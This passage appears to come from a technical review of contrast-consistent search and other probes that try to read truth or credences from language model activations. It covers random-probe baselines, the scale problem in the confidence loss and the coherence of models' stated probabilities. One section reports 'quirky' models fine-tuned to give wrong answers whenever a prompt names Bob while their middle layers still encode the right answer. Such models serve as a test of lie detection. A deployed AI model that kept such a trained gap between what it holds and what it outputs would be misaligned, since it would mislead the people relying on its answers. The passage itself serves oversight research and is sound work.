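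Neither version needs a random start. On datasets where CCS reached the same accuracy from every start, both versions matched it to within about a point. On the others, they generally scored between the worst and best CCS runs. On one set of questions about textual entailment, for example, CCS scored from 49% to 90% on the answer word, and the two versions scored 82% and 73%. The reformulation therefore stops the results from depending on a random start but doesn't make the probe better at finding truth.

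It also shows when a dataset contains more than one candidate. If the pairs differ mainly in truth, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. On COPA, a dataset about likely causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out, and probes along the top direction were right about half the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the strongest activations along that direction, which seemed to separate pleasant answers from unpleasant ones, such as "I smiled at him" from "I confronted him" for "A man cut in front of me in the long line". Probes along the second direction were right 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, at 68%.

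A few extreme examples are weak evidence that the top direction represents sentiment, but its low accuracy shows that it doesn't represent the right answer. COPA is a useful case because the distracting feature was already in the dataset and nobody added it on purpose. The researchers needed labels to learn that the lower-ranked direction was better.

They also applied the method to statements about which country a city is in, using correct and incorrect countries in both plain and negated forms. The method found one direction for whether the statement was true, one for whether it would be true without the "not", and one for whether it contained "not". The second direction matches the polarity-dependent one from earlier studies of negation, so even in simple factual data a probe could find a direction close to truth instead of truth itself.

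### Random probes and many good directions

If truth or something like it is prominent in a model's activations, a probe may do well without much help from its training. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested untrained probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. He used only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He scored each random probe with its answers as given and with them flipped, and kept the better score, as the original CCS study had. On some easy datasets the random probes averaged 75% accuracy.

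Roger concludes that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than a coin toss, and that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. A CCS co-author replied that the margin looked large to him, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy makes errors five times rarer. He also took the success of random probes as a sign that accurate directions are prominent, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most other models and datasets. A random probe hasn't been fitted to anything, so its 75% accuracy must come from the activations and from the choice of which end means "true". This supports the view that probes read information already in the activations rather than create it by fitting, but it also makes high accuracy on an easy dataset weaker evidence that the training singled out a belief.

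Roger then looked for other directions that worked just as well. He trained a CCS probe, trained another whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and repeated this for 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all the datasets, accuracy was 92% in the first round and 91% in the second, and average accuracy fell only slightly over all 20. Combinations of these directions often work as well. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, there are about a million candidates, so picking one takes at least 20 yes-or-no facts, more than the few Burns had hoped would be enough.

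The CCS author replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to find a unique direction, and that the 20 directions would be equivalent for his purposes if they sorted statements into true and false in roughly the same way. That is fair if the aim is a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't help someone who wants a credence, because two probes can agree on every answer and still give the same statement 0.6 and 0.95.

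Roger also removed from the activations the direction between the average true text and the average false text. This reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%, whereas removing the direction that CCS had found hardly mattered. He infers that CCS misses part of the information about truth. The experiment may reveal less about language models than it seems to, because removing the first direction gives the true and false texts the same average, and a linear probe can rarely separate two groups with the same average in any data.

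Without the right-angle constraint used to find the 20 directions, CCS found roughly the same direction from different random starts, at least on datasets where it was accurate. Roger notes that a cosine similarity of 0.4 would already be high in activations of this size, and two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. He also found that a single probe trained on all the datasets was about as accurate as separate probes. Both results are evidence against fitting as the explanation for the probe's direction. They are consistent with the probe finding a credence or some other feature that many question-answering datasets share.

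Roger's results for the probabilities are quite different. In the original study's plot of CCS outputs, most were near 0 or 1 and the two halves of each pair were opposite, but the plot showed the training pairs. When Roger repeated it on new pairs, the probe often gave high probabilities to both halves or low ones to both. The loss on new pairs was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. The answers were still mostly right because the probe's output was usually closer to 0 or 1 for the half it had right. For example, if the correct answer is yes and the probe outputs 0.99 for "Yes" and 0.7 for "No", averaging 0.99 and 1 − 0.7 gives a 0.645 probability of "Yes". The answer is right even though the two outputs are far from summing to 1.

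This is the clearest evidence for fitting. The probes' accuracy carried over to new pairs, so it came from the activations, but in these runs much of their coherence did not carry over. Roger concludes that the probes had severely overfitted their training data. Training already included a mild penalty on large weights, and removing it made the loss on new pairs much worse. The CCS author replied that the difference between training and test pairs matters less for a method without labels, because researchers can train the probe on the same questions they want answered. That works for getting answers, but the coherence is then no evidence of credences in the activations, because the probe may have enough weights to produce it by itself.

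Roger also tried adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer. On the last layer of GPT-J, this made CCS much less accurate, but a supervised probe did as well as before. CCS was less sensitive to the addition eight layers earlier, and the addition made no difference on UnifiedQA. As with the three wordings on Mistral-7B, the information was still available to a probe trained with labels but had become harder to find without them.

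*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reported failures on plain statements. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Schouten and Bloem add that CCS failed in several of their experimental settings, possibly because it was learning something else. A probe that is coherent but unrelated to truth may be reading another feature or creating the coherence itself through fitting, and low accuracy alone doesn't show which.

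### Models trained to give wrong answers

CCS was designed to recover the right answer when a model's output is wrong. The planted features show CCS failing, but they don't test this ability. To test it, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. These were trained to give the right answer when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it contained Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and he judges product reviews by whether they contain any word from a list of positive words.

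They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each dataset, and tested them on Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. This imitated a future in which people can check only a model's easy answers and the model may be wrong on purpose. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe trained to give Bob's answers averaged 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions, and a probe trained on the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The table gives the share of this gap that each method recovered, averaged over models and datasets.

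| Method | Uses labels | Trained on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Yes | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Yes | Alice's easy questions | 0.72 |
| Difference in means | Yes | Alice's easy questions | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Alice's easy questions | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | Alice's easy questions | 0.60 |
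| CCS | Only for direction | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| PCA on pair differences | Only for direction | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| PCA on pair differences | Only for direction | All questions | 0.36 |
| CCS | Only for direction | All questions | 0.15 |

The supervised results are good evidence that the model's middle layers carry the right answer even when it is about to give Bob's wrong one. Probes trained only on easy questions could extract much of this information on hard ones, and a probe trained with the true answers on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes copied the model's output instead.

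CCS did worse but still recovered about half of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.71. It did as well as the best supervised probe on product reviews (0.93 against 0.92) but much worse on textual entailment (0.35 against 0.86). CCS and PCA rarely switched to giving Bob's answers, while many supervised probes that did well on Alice's questions failed on Bob's. For CCS and PCA, performance on Alice's questions closely predicted performance on Bob's, so a researcher could tell from the questions with known answers whether a probe would work on the others.

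CCS doesn't need labels, so a researcher could also train it on every question, including Bob's hard ones, as its inventors intended. Trained this way, it recovered only 15% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.58, even though the researchers used the true answers to decide which end of its scale meant "true". Mallen and colleagues conclude that the unsupervised methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. The methods' good results depended on training with easy questions where the model behaved truthfully, and a researcher has to know which questions those are.

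Training also depended on uniform wording. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template but −1% with a varied mixture of templates, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When the researchers put the varied texts inside a fixed frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52%.

The quirky models provide the best evidence that CCS reads a credence, because they rule out the simplest alternative, that the probe copies the model's output. But the probe could still be reading what Alice would say, since Alice is always right. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also stopped following the model's output when the researchers moved them to Alice's prompts, which suggests that both characters' answers can be read whichever name appears. If so, a consistency-trained probe could find at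 least two sets of answers, which may explain the poor results after training on all questions. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may also have made the truth more prominent than it is in ordinary models.

### Harmful statements and their negations

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* judges a probe by whether its outputs for a statement fit its outputs for an opposite statement, whereas the experiments described so far rely mainly on accuracy. It trains ordinary CCS probes on pairs of one harmful and one safe statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In one dataset of 1,250 statements, the safe and harmful versions differ only by a negation. Each statement appears once with "Yes" after it and once with "No", so the probe gives four outputs per pair.

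The paper computes two numbers from these, and values near zero are best for both. Polar consistency is half the sum of two squared differences, one between the outputs for "safe, Yes" and "harmful, No" and the other between the outputs for "safe, No" and "harmful, Yes". It has a minus sign if the probe's output is higher for the safe statement on one answer and for the harmful statement on the other. The contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" outputs plus the product of the two "No" outputs, so it is high when the probe gives both statements a high "Yes" output or both a high "No" output. In the paper's example, a probe's "Yes" and "No" outputs are 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, which gives a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17.

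The contradiction index is necessary because a lazy probe, which outputs 0.5 for everything, has a polar consistency of zero, the ideal value. Its contradiction index is 0.5. Among the larger models, at layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41. A perfectly symmetric probe with outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29 would have the same index. The typical accurate probe was therefore much closer to the lazy probe than to the example.

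The evaluation covered 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28% of the layers reached 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in the smaller ones. The control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the shape of the sentence but removes the opposition. In the larger models, this worsened polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. The difference between negated and rephrased pairs was much smaller (0.030 and 0.073).

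The control makes it unlikely that the probes only detected an extra word in the sentence. It is also evidence against fitting, since a probe whose coherence came from its own weights should have been less sensitive to whether the negation was real. But the control doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the metrics reflect encoded beliefs. Safe statements are also kinder, and a polite speaker would usually endorse them, so a probe that reads any of these properties would respond to "not" and ignore "ttt". The paper also reports that instruction-tuned models gave more consistent results, and interprets this as a sign of more coherent internal beliefs. But instruction tuning also teaches models to reject harmful statements, so it could equally have made disapproval more prominent.

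## Are the probe's outputs degrees of belief?

The experiments with planted features and quirky models mostly scored a probe on which answer it favoured, or on whether it ranked true statements above false ones. But a degree of belief also has a size. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and someone who gives it 0.99 both expect rain, but the second has more reason to cancel a picnic. For a probe's output of 0.93 to be a credence, something about the model has to make it 0.93 rather than 0.6 or 0.99. The rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one can't do this, because 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy it as well as 0.93 and 0.07.

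### Why opposite statements fix no scale

Suppose a probe's log-odds are z for a statement and −z for its negation. The outputs sum to 1 whatever z is, so they still sum to 1 if we multiply every log-odds by the same number. A probability of 0.6 has log-odds of about 0.41. Multiplying by 11.3 turns this into 4.6, a probability of 0.99, while the negation goes from 0.4 to 0.01. Both pairs are coherent, and the scaling doesn't change the probe's yes-or-no answers or its ranking of the statements. Cubing the log-odds also preserves coherence, as does any other change that keeps the two log-odds equal in size and opposite in sign. The same changes are possible in the autoencoder that Zhu and colleagues trained on dice questions, since its sign flip concerns only an event and its complement.

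Three statements of which exactly one is true are a more demanding case. Suppose a model gives three runners probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of winning a race. The log-odds are 0, −0.69 and −1.61. The table shows how these probabilities, and a pair of 0.6 and 0.4, change when we stretch or shrink the log-odds.

| Log-odds multiplied by | Pair | Sum | Three runners | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1 | 0.50, 0.41, 0.31 | 1.22 |
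| 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.31 | 1 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 11.3 | 0.99, 0.01 | 1 | 0.50, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50 |

The three probabilities sum to one only on the original scale, so three-way questions are a good test for a probe trained only on pairs.

Requiring the three probabilities to sum to 1 fixes the scale of the log-odds well only if the model is unsure of the answer. If there is a clear favourite and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, doubling the log-odds lowers the sum to 0.92, but multiplying the original log-odds by five gives a sum of 0.99, because the favourite's output is then close to 1 and the others are close to 0.

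The scale also becomes arbitrary again if a researcher repairs the outputs afterwards. The doubled outputs for the three runners sum to 0.74, and dividing them by that sum gives 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. Hess and Levine show that the nearest coherent list under the binary KL divergence is found by adding the same constant to every log-odds, which here gives 0.63, 0.30 and 0.06. Both repairs produce coherent numbers, but neither recovers 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and both remove the incoherence that showed the scale was wrong.

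### What the confidence term rewards

The confidence term in the CCS loss increases the probe's scale, which pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1. The consistency term is zero for any coherent pair, so the loss is the square of the smaller output, which is 0.0001 for (0.99, 0.01), 0.16 for (0.6, 0.4) and 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5). If a model gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, a probe that reads this credence correctly has the highest loss possible for a coherent pair. Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to rule out probes that output 0.5 for everything, but it penalises an output of 0.5 just as much when the model is undecided.

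If the two halves of every pair lie on opposite sides of zero, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the final confidence depends on when training stops. Farquhar and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes over the data with no penalty on large weights, and used a learning rate ten times higher for the T5 models than for Chinchilla. Neither choice was related to how sure the models were. Pairs whose halves fall on the same side of zero can keep the weights finite, because large weights give those pairs a loss of 1 or more. But the size of the weights then reflects how scattered the activations are along the probe's direction, so it matches the model's uncertainty only if the scatter does.

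The confidence term also rewards incoherence. Let a be the larger of the two outputs and b the other, so that the loss is (a + b − 1)² + b². A coherent pair has b = 1 − a, but for a fixed a the loss is lowest at b = (1 − a)/2, half the coherent value. The table gives four cases. Its last column is the probability of "Yes" that CCS reports if a is the output for "Yes" and b minimizes the loss.

| Larger output | Coherent partner | Loss | Partner with the lowest loss | Loss | Reported probability |
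|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.93 |

A probe gains most from incoherence when it is least sure, and the gain shrinks almost to zero as its larger output nears 1. A linear probe can't set each output separately, but a negative constant lowers both outputs in every pair, which pushes them all toward incoherence. Averaging then removes the incoherence but overstates confidence, for example giving 0.70 where the larger output was 0.6.

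Farquhar and colleagues' symmetric version of the confidence term, which also counts outputs near 1 as confident, only partly solves this, because uncertain pairs can now move away from coherence in either direction. If a probe must give every text the same output, 0.4 and 0.6 each have a loss of 0.2, while 0.5, the only coherent constant, still has a higher loss of 0.25. The pair (0.6, 0.2) also still has a loss of 0.08, and its mirror image (0.8, 0.4) now does too, while the coherent pair (0.6, 0.4) stays at 0.16.

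Giving the confidence term less weight would reduce the problem. With a weight of w, the partner with the lowest loss is (1 − a)/(1 + w), which approaches the coherent value as w approaches zero. But at a weight of zero, the lazy probe, whose outputs are all near 0.5, has as low a loss as any other. With even a small weight, a coherent probe's loss still falls as its outputs become more extreme.

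### Other ways to reward decisiveness

Hess and Levine write the general objective as a measure of incoherence plus a measure of indecisiveness. They propose several versions of the indecisiveness measure that would also work for more than two events. One penalizes the probe by the highest entropy of any probability distribution that agrees with the coherent list nearest to its outputs. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely. For a statement and its negation, the penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 0.67 at 0.6 and 0.33 at 0.9. Another version replaces the logarithm in the entropy with a different proper scoring rule. They also suggest rewarding the probe for its distance from the least decisive coherent list.

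Like the original, all of these terms penalise a probe most for giving 50%, even when that is the model's actual credence. Hess and Levine say that if several probes all give a coin flip a 50% chance of heads, "then that is a coherent belief", but their decisiveness terms would train the probes away from it.

Their last suggestion is to drop the decisiveness term and measure incoherence with the KL divergence. Noise in the log-odds makes both the squared consistency term and the KL version smaller for confident probes. The expected KL term is about S²p(1 − p)/2, where S² is the variance of the noise, so it is lowest when p is close to 0 or 1. They count this as an advantage, since the incoherence term then rewards decisiveness by itself. The reward is weaker than with the squared term, because moving from 0.5 to 0.95 makes the KL term about five times smaller and the squared term about 28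 times smaller. With either term, if the model is unsure, the probe can get the reward only by outputting probabilities more extreme than the model's credences.

Training on three-way questions as well as pairs could replace part of the confidence term. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is coherent on pairs, but its outputs for three exclusive options sum to 1.5. No constant output is coherent on both kinds of question, so this would rule out constant probes without rewarding outputs near 0 or 1. A probe could still detect how many options a question has and output 1/2 or 1/3 accordingly. Its outputs would be coherent but uninformative, so researchers would still need a way to exclude it.

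### Probes whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, suggest giving up the idea that CCS produces probabilities. They point out that the final answer depends only on which half of the pair has the higher log-odds, so it is "Yes" whenever θ · (φ⁺ − φ⁻) is positive, where θ is the probe's weights and φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two normalised activations. The probe's constant cancels, and multiplying the weights by any positive number doesn't change the answer.

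They also trained CCS on UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the question, and its decoder, which produces the answer, using yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the encoder's last layer, the probe's outputs were far more confident than on the decoder's, but only 52% of its answers to new questions were right. On the decoder's last layer, the outputs clustered around 0.5, and 98% of the answers were right. Taken as probabilities, the encoder outputs were far too confident and the decoder outputs far too cautious. This is probably because the encoder's activations varied a lot along some direction unrelated to the answer, while the decoder's paired activations differed by a small amount that nearly always had the right sign.

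Their own objective doesn't produce probabilities at all. It fixes the length of the weights at 1 and minimises

λ · (average of (a + b)²) − (1 − λ) · (average of (a − b)²)

where a and b are now the positions of a pair's two halves along the probe's direction. The first part is small when the halves are opposite, the second is large when they are far apart, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 0.5 this equals 2ab, averaged over the pairs, which is the quantity that Schouten and Bloem minimise in their exact version of CCS. Fry and colleagues found that directions most like those of CCS need a λ of at least 0.9, so CCS seems to care much more about keeping the halves opposite than about pulling them apart.

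CCS averaged 71.1% accuracy over four sets of activations and five datasets, and the new objective averaged 75.6% with λ chosen for accuracy. Choosing λ this way used labels from the training questions, so the comparison is unfair to CCS. Several objectives that don't use probabilities, including PCA at 73.1%, did about as well as CCS or better. Finding the answers therefore doesn't require the sigmoid or the 0-to-1 scale, so accuracy is little evidence about whether the scale means anything.

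The simplest way for a researcher to set the scale with labels is to multiply all of a probe's log-odds by one number, chosen so that, for example, about 70% of the statements that get 0.7 are true. This calibrates the probe, but its outputs may then differ from the model's credences. If an underconfident model has a credence of 0.6 in each of a group of statements, and 90% of them are true, a calibrated probe will output 0.9. The earlier finding that small probes recovered a calibrated signal from a forecasting model, even though the model's stated probability distorted it, is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may hold a better credence than it states, or the probe may have learned to correct the model from the outcomes it was trained on.

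### If the model's own credences are incoherent

Consistency training assumes that the credences it looks for are coherent. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in "The bridge is safe" and 0.5 in "The bridge is not safe". A probe that outputs both correctly has a consistency loss of 0.04 and a confidence loss of 0.25. A probe that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has almost no loss, so training will move towards those outputs if the activations allow. Even if the probe kept the correct outputs, averaging 0.7 with 1 − 0.5 would give 0.6 and hide the incoherence.

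Hess and Levine would train many probes on different layers and wordings and measure how far the probes' outputs are from coherence. Each probe may capture one of the model's rules of thumb. If the distance is large, they suggest, the model may not have beliefs about those statements, or the probes may have missed the right rules. The model might also have beliefs that are incoherent. People often judge a conjunction to be more likely than one of its parts, and we don't conclude that they have no opinion about it.

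Recent studies have measured the coherence of models' stated probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability. A prompt might contain a news source's track record and its report of some event. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely the event was, how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the event was if the source was careful and if it was careless. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the source is careful, and a probability for the event of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The event should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.70 when asked directly, the gap is 0.42 in log-odds.

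Potash excluded questions whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 are almost automatically coherent. To separate contradictions from unstable answers, he also asked some questions in three wordings and estimated how much of the gap persisted across them. The table gives the results in log-odds. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight.

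| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Average error against the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.41 |
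| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.50 |

The best two models were coherent to within about two percentage points on average. Four of the seven had a persistent gap clearly above zero, though GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. The sample had only 90 questions of this type. All seven models were nearly coherent when the prompt gave every probability as a number in an artificial problem. The gaps grew when the prompt used words like "usually" and when the event required several claims to all be true.

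The result most relevant to CCS is that the simple checks passed almost everywhere, including the check that the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to one. A model can therefore satisfy the one law that CCS trains on and still break another, so passing that check is weak evidence that a set of credences is coherent as a whole.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used a more general measure. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities behind the odds are incoherent. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day's return, each in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. Betting on the two ranges separately and against the combination guarantees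 a profit of 0.0334, which divided by the three bets is about 0.011 per unit staked.

The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit also equals the distance from the model's list to the nearest coherent one, measured by the largest change to any single probability. Making Mistral Small 3.2's list coherent therefore required changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 0.2 on average. The models differed much less in accuracy.

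Adding a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% made GPT-OSS-120B's answers significantly less coherent, while asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of the incoherence. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The model's incoherence therefore came mostly from stable differences between its answers to separate questions.

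These are probabilities that models state, and their internal credences may differ. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of the responses, which may not correspond to "true" beliefs. Potash's models also reasoned for between 400 and 16,900 tokens per answer on average, so they may have calculated probabilities that no single activation contained beforehand. The internal credences could be more coherent than the stated ones if putting them into words adds errors, or less coherent if the reasoning removes errors. CCS resembles the separate sessions more than the single prompt, since the model processes the two halves of a contrast pair separately.

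A probe trained without a consistency term can give some evidence about the activations themselves. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used labels to train calibrated probes on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One probe estimated the probabilities that a statement was true, false or neither, where "neither" covered statements about invented places, drugs or words. Another did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they used, a conditional is neither true nor false when x is false, so the probability that the conditional is "neither" must be at least the probability that x is false. They tested whether the probes' outputs satisfied this inequality and three similar ones.

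At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied all four inequalities exactly, but the probabilities were usually close to a coherent set. Making them coherent typically required an adjustment of 1.5 percentage points per probability for statements about city locations, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for word definitions. This is some evidence that nearly coherent probabilities can be extracted from activations without a consistency objective.

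The probes' coherence is limited evidence about credences, because the labels for the conditionals followed the same logic as the test, so the probes may have learned part of their coherence from the labels. Coherence is also easier when most outputs are near 0 or 1, which may help explain why outputs for the clear-cut facts about cities came closest to it. One of the three types of probe gave noticeably less coherent numbers. Dies and colleagues estimated conditional probabilities in two ways, which ranked beliefs similarly by how well they held up alongside other beliefs but gave very different absolute scores. They conclude that the outputs are estimates of how strongly the activations support a statement, not direct observations of a single set of credences in the model.

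### Is there a credence to read?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about scientists' statements that attribute credences to language models. The first is that we should generally take these statements literally. A scientist who says that a model is 90% confident is expressing a true or false belief about the model's mental state. The second is that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. The third is that, even if models have credences, these attributions may be generally false, because the experimental techniques may not track the truth.

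Their third claim is about the techniques researchers use to evaluate language models in general, but the scale argument gives a reason to apply it to CCS. Two CCS probes can have the same direction, give the same answers and be equally coherent while one outputs 0.6 for a statement and the other outputs 0.99. If the model has a credence in the statement, at most one of these outputs matches it, and the probes' coherence and accuracy don't show which.

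Farquhar and colleagues avoid the debate about whether models believe anything. For their purposes, it matters only that something in a model's weights lets it make consistently successful predictions, and they want access to it. This is reasonable if the aim is to get right answers out of a model. But it doesn't explain what a probe output of 0.93 means, since success at answering doesn't depend on the number.

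A more direct reply to the sceptics is to define a model's credence by its output. We can ask whether a statement is true, take the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next token, and divide each by their sum. Dies and colleagues use such a number to measure how firmly a model holds to its first answer under questioning. On this definition, models automatically have credences, and anyone with access to the token probabilities can measure them.

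The definition also handles scale better than CCS does. Language models are trained to predict text with a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. If "True" follows a certain kind of text 60% of the time, a model minimizes its average loss on that text by giving "True" a probability of 0.6. The definition's scale therefore comes from the model's training, whereas a CCS probe gets its scale from an objective that rewards extreme numbers.

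But the 60% describes which text is likely to come next. A model that continues a conversation between people who share a misconception should give it a high probability, even if the model's activations indicate that the misconception is wrong. For example, a quirky model trained to copy Bob's errors gives a high probability to a wrong sum when the prompt contains Bob's name. By this definition the model believes the wrong sum, although probes can extract the right answer from its middle layers. The division also guarantees coherence only between the two answers to one question. The probabilities of "True" for a statement and for its negation come from separate prompts, so they need not sum to one.

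This definition would also defeat the original purpose of consistency training. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that could find a model's knowledge when its output contradicts that knowledge. If the output defines the credence, any probe whose result differs from the output is wrong about the credence.

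## Which controls can tell reading from fitting?

People who disagree about what a model's credence is can still check whether a probe's coherence comes from the model or from the probe's own weights. Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random tag that only the probe can learn, can't be used for this check on true-or-false statements without changes.

### Random answers need something that recurs

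The control task works because words recur, so a probe can reuse the tags it learned in training. But a statement like "The Danube flows through Vienna" usually occurs once. If researchers give every statement a random truth value, the training statements hold no information about the truth values of new ones, so a probe of any size will get about half of the new ones right.

Selectivity is then high for a trivial reason. Any probe with 84% accuracy on the real statements has a selectivity of 34 points, however much it can memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* had the same problem with its word sequences.

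Random values can serve as a control if each one is attached to something that appears in both the training and test sets. Researchers could take 200 cities with 20 statements about each, assign each city a value by coin toss, train on half of each city's statements and test on the other half. A probe can then succeed by recognising the city and remembering its value, and a probe with more capacity should succeed more often. One value per topic would be easier to memorise than one per city.

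*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used a structured control of this kind for supervised probes on reasoning text. The probes predicted whether an activation, copied into a run that answers without reasoning, would lead to the right answer. Because positions in the text recur, one control gave each position a fixed random label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 and the control probes about 0.61. Since 0.5 is chance, the control probes must have learned to recognise positions to some extent. Another control, which shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, averaged about 0.55. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the real probes averaged 0.80 and the two controls about 0.60 and 0.53.

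For contrast pairs, a researcher could label the "Yes" text with the city's coin toss and the "No" text with its opposite, then test a supervised probe on new questions about the same cities. If the probe did well, that would show that a linear probe can give coherent but meaningless answers to new questions. The probe might well fail, because it would need activations that combine the city with the answer word. No published study seems to have run this control on contrast pairs. The control would also measure only what a probe can do when trained on random answers, whereas CCS trains without any answers. To find out what CCS training does by itself, researchers have to scramble something that the training uses.

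### Giving each statement the wrong partner

CCS training uses the fact that two texts belong together, so the natural thing to scramble is the pairing.

Swapping the two halves of some pairs isn't enough to test a CCS probe, because the CCS loss stays the same when p⁺ and p⁻ change places. Swapping the normalised halves therefore doesn't change any probe's loss. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used this kind of swap on a different type of probe, for evaluation awareness, which looks for a difference in the activations between prompts that announce a test and ordinary prompts. The direction of such a probe is the average difference between paired activations, so reversing the sign of randomly chosen differences makes the average meaningless and leaves everything else in place.

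Swapping before normalisation has a misleading effect. Each of the two groups then contains both "Yes" and "No" texts, so subtracting the group's average no longer removes the answer word. The probe learns to tell "Yes" from "No", and will be coherent and confident on new pairs but right about half the time.

A proper control would normalise the activations as usual, then pair each "Yes" text with the "No" text of a different, randomly chosen question. "Are cats mammals? Yes" might be paired with "Is Paris in France? No". When there are more weights than training pairs, this should make little difference to the training loss, because the argument from counting weights applies to any pairs. If CCS reaches the same training loss on mismatched pairs as on matched ones, its low loss is no evidence that it found anything.

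To be coherent on new mismatched pairs, a probe would have to give each "Yes" text the opposite log-odds to every "No" text it might be paired with. All the "Yes" texts would then need the same log-odds, and centring forces that shared value to be zero. The only coherent probe is therefore one that outputs 0.5 for everything.

This gives a test that needs no retraining, which is to run a trained probe on new questions and compute the consistency term once with the right partners and once with random ones. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for true texts and 0.1 for false texts, and half of the right answers are yes. With the right partners, the term is 0. With random partners, half of the pairs become (0.9, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.1), which each have a term of 0.64, so the average is 0.32. A probe that only fitted its training pairs should be about equally incoherent with either set of partners. A lazy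 probe has tiny values for both, so the ratio of the two numbers is more informative than their difference.

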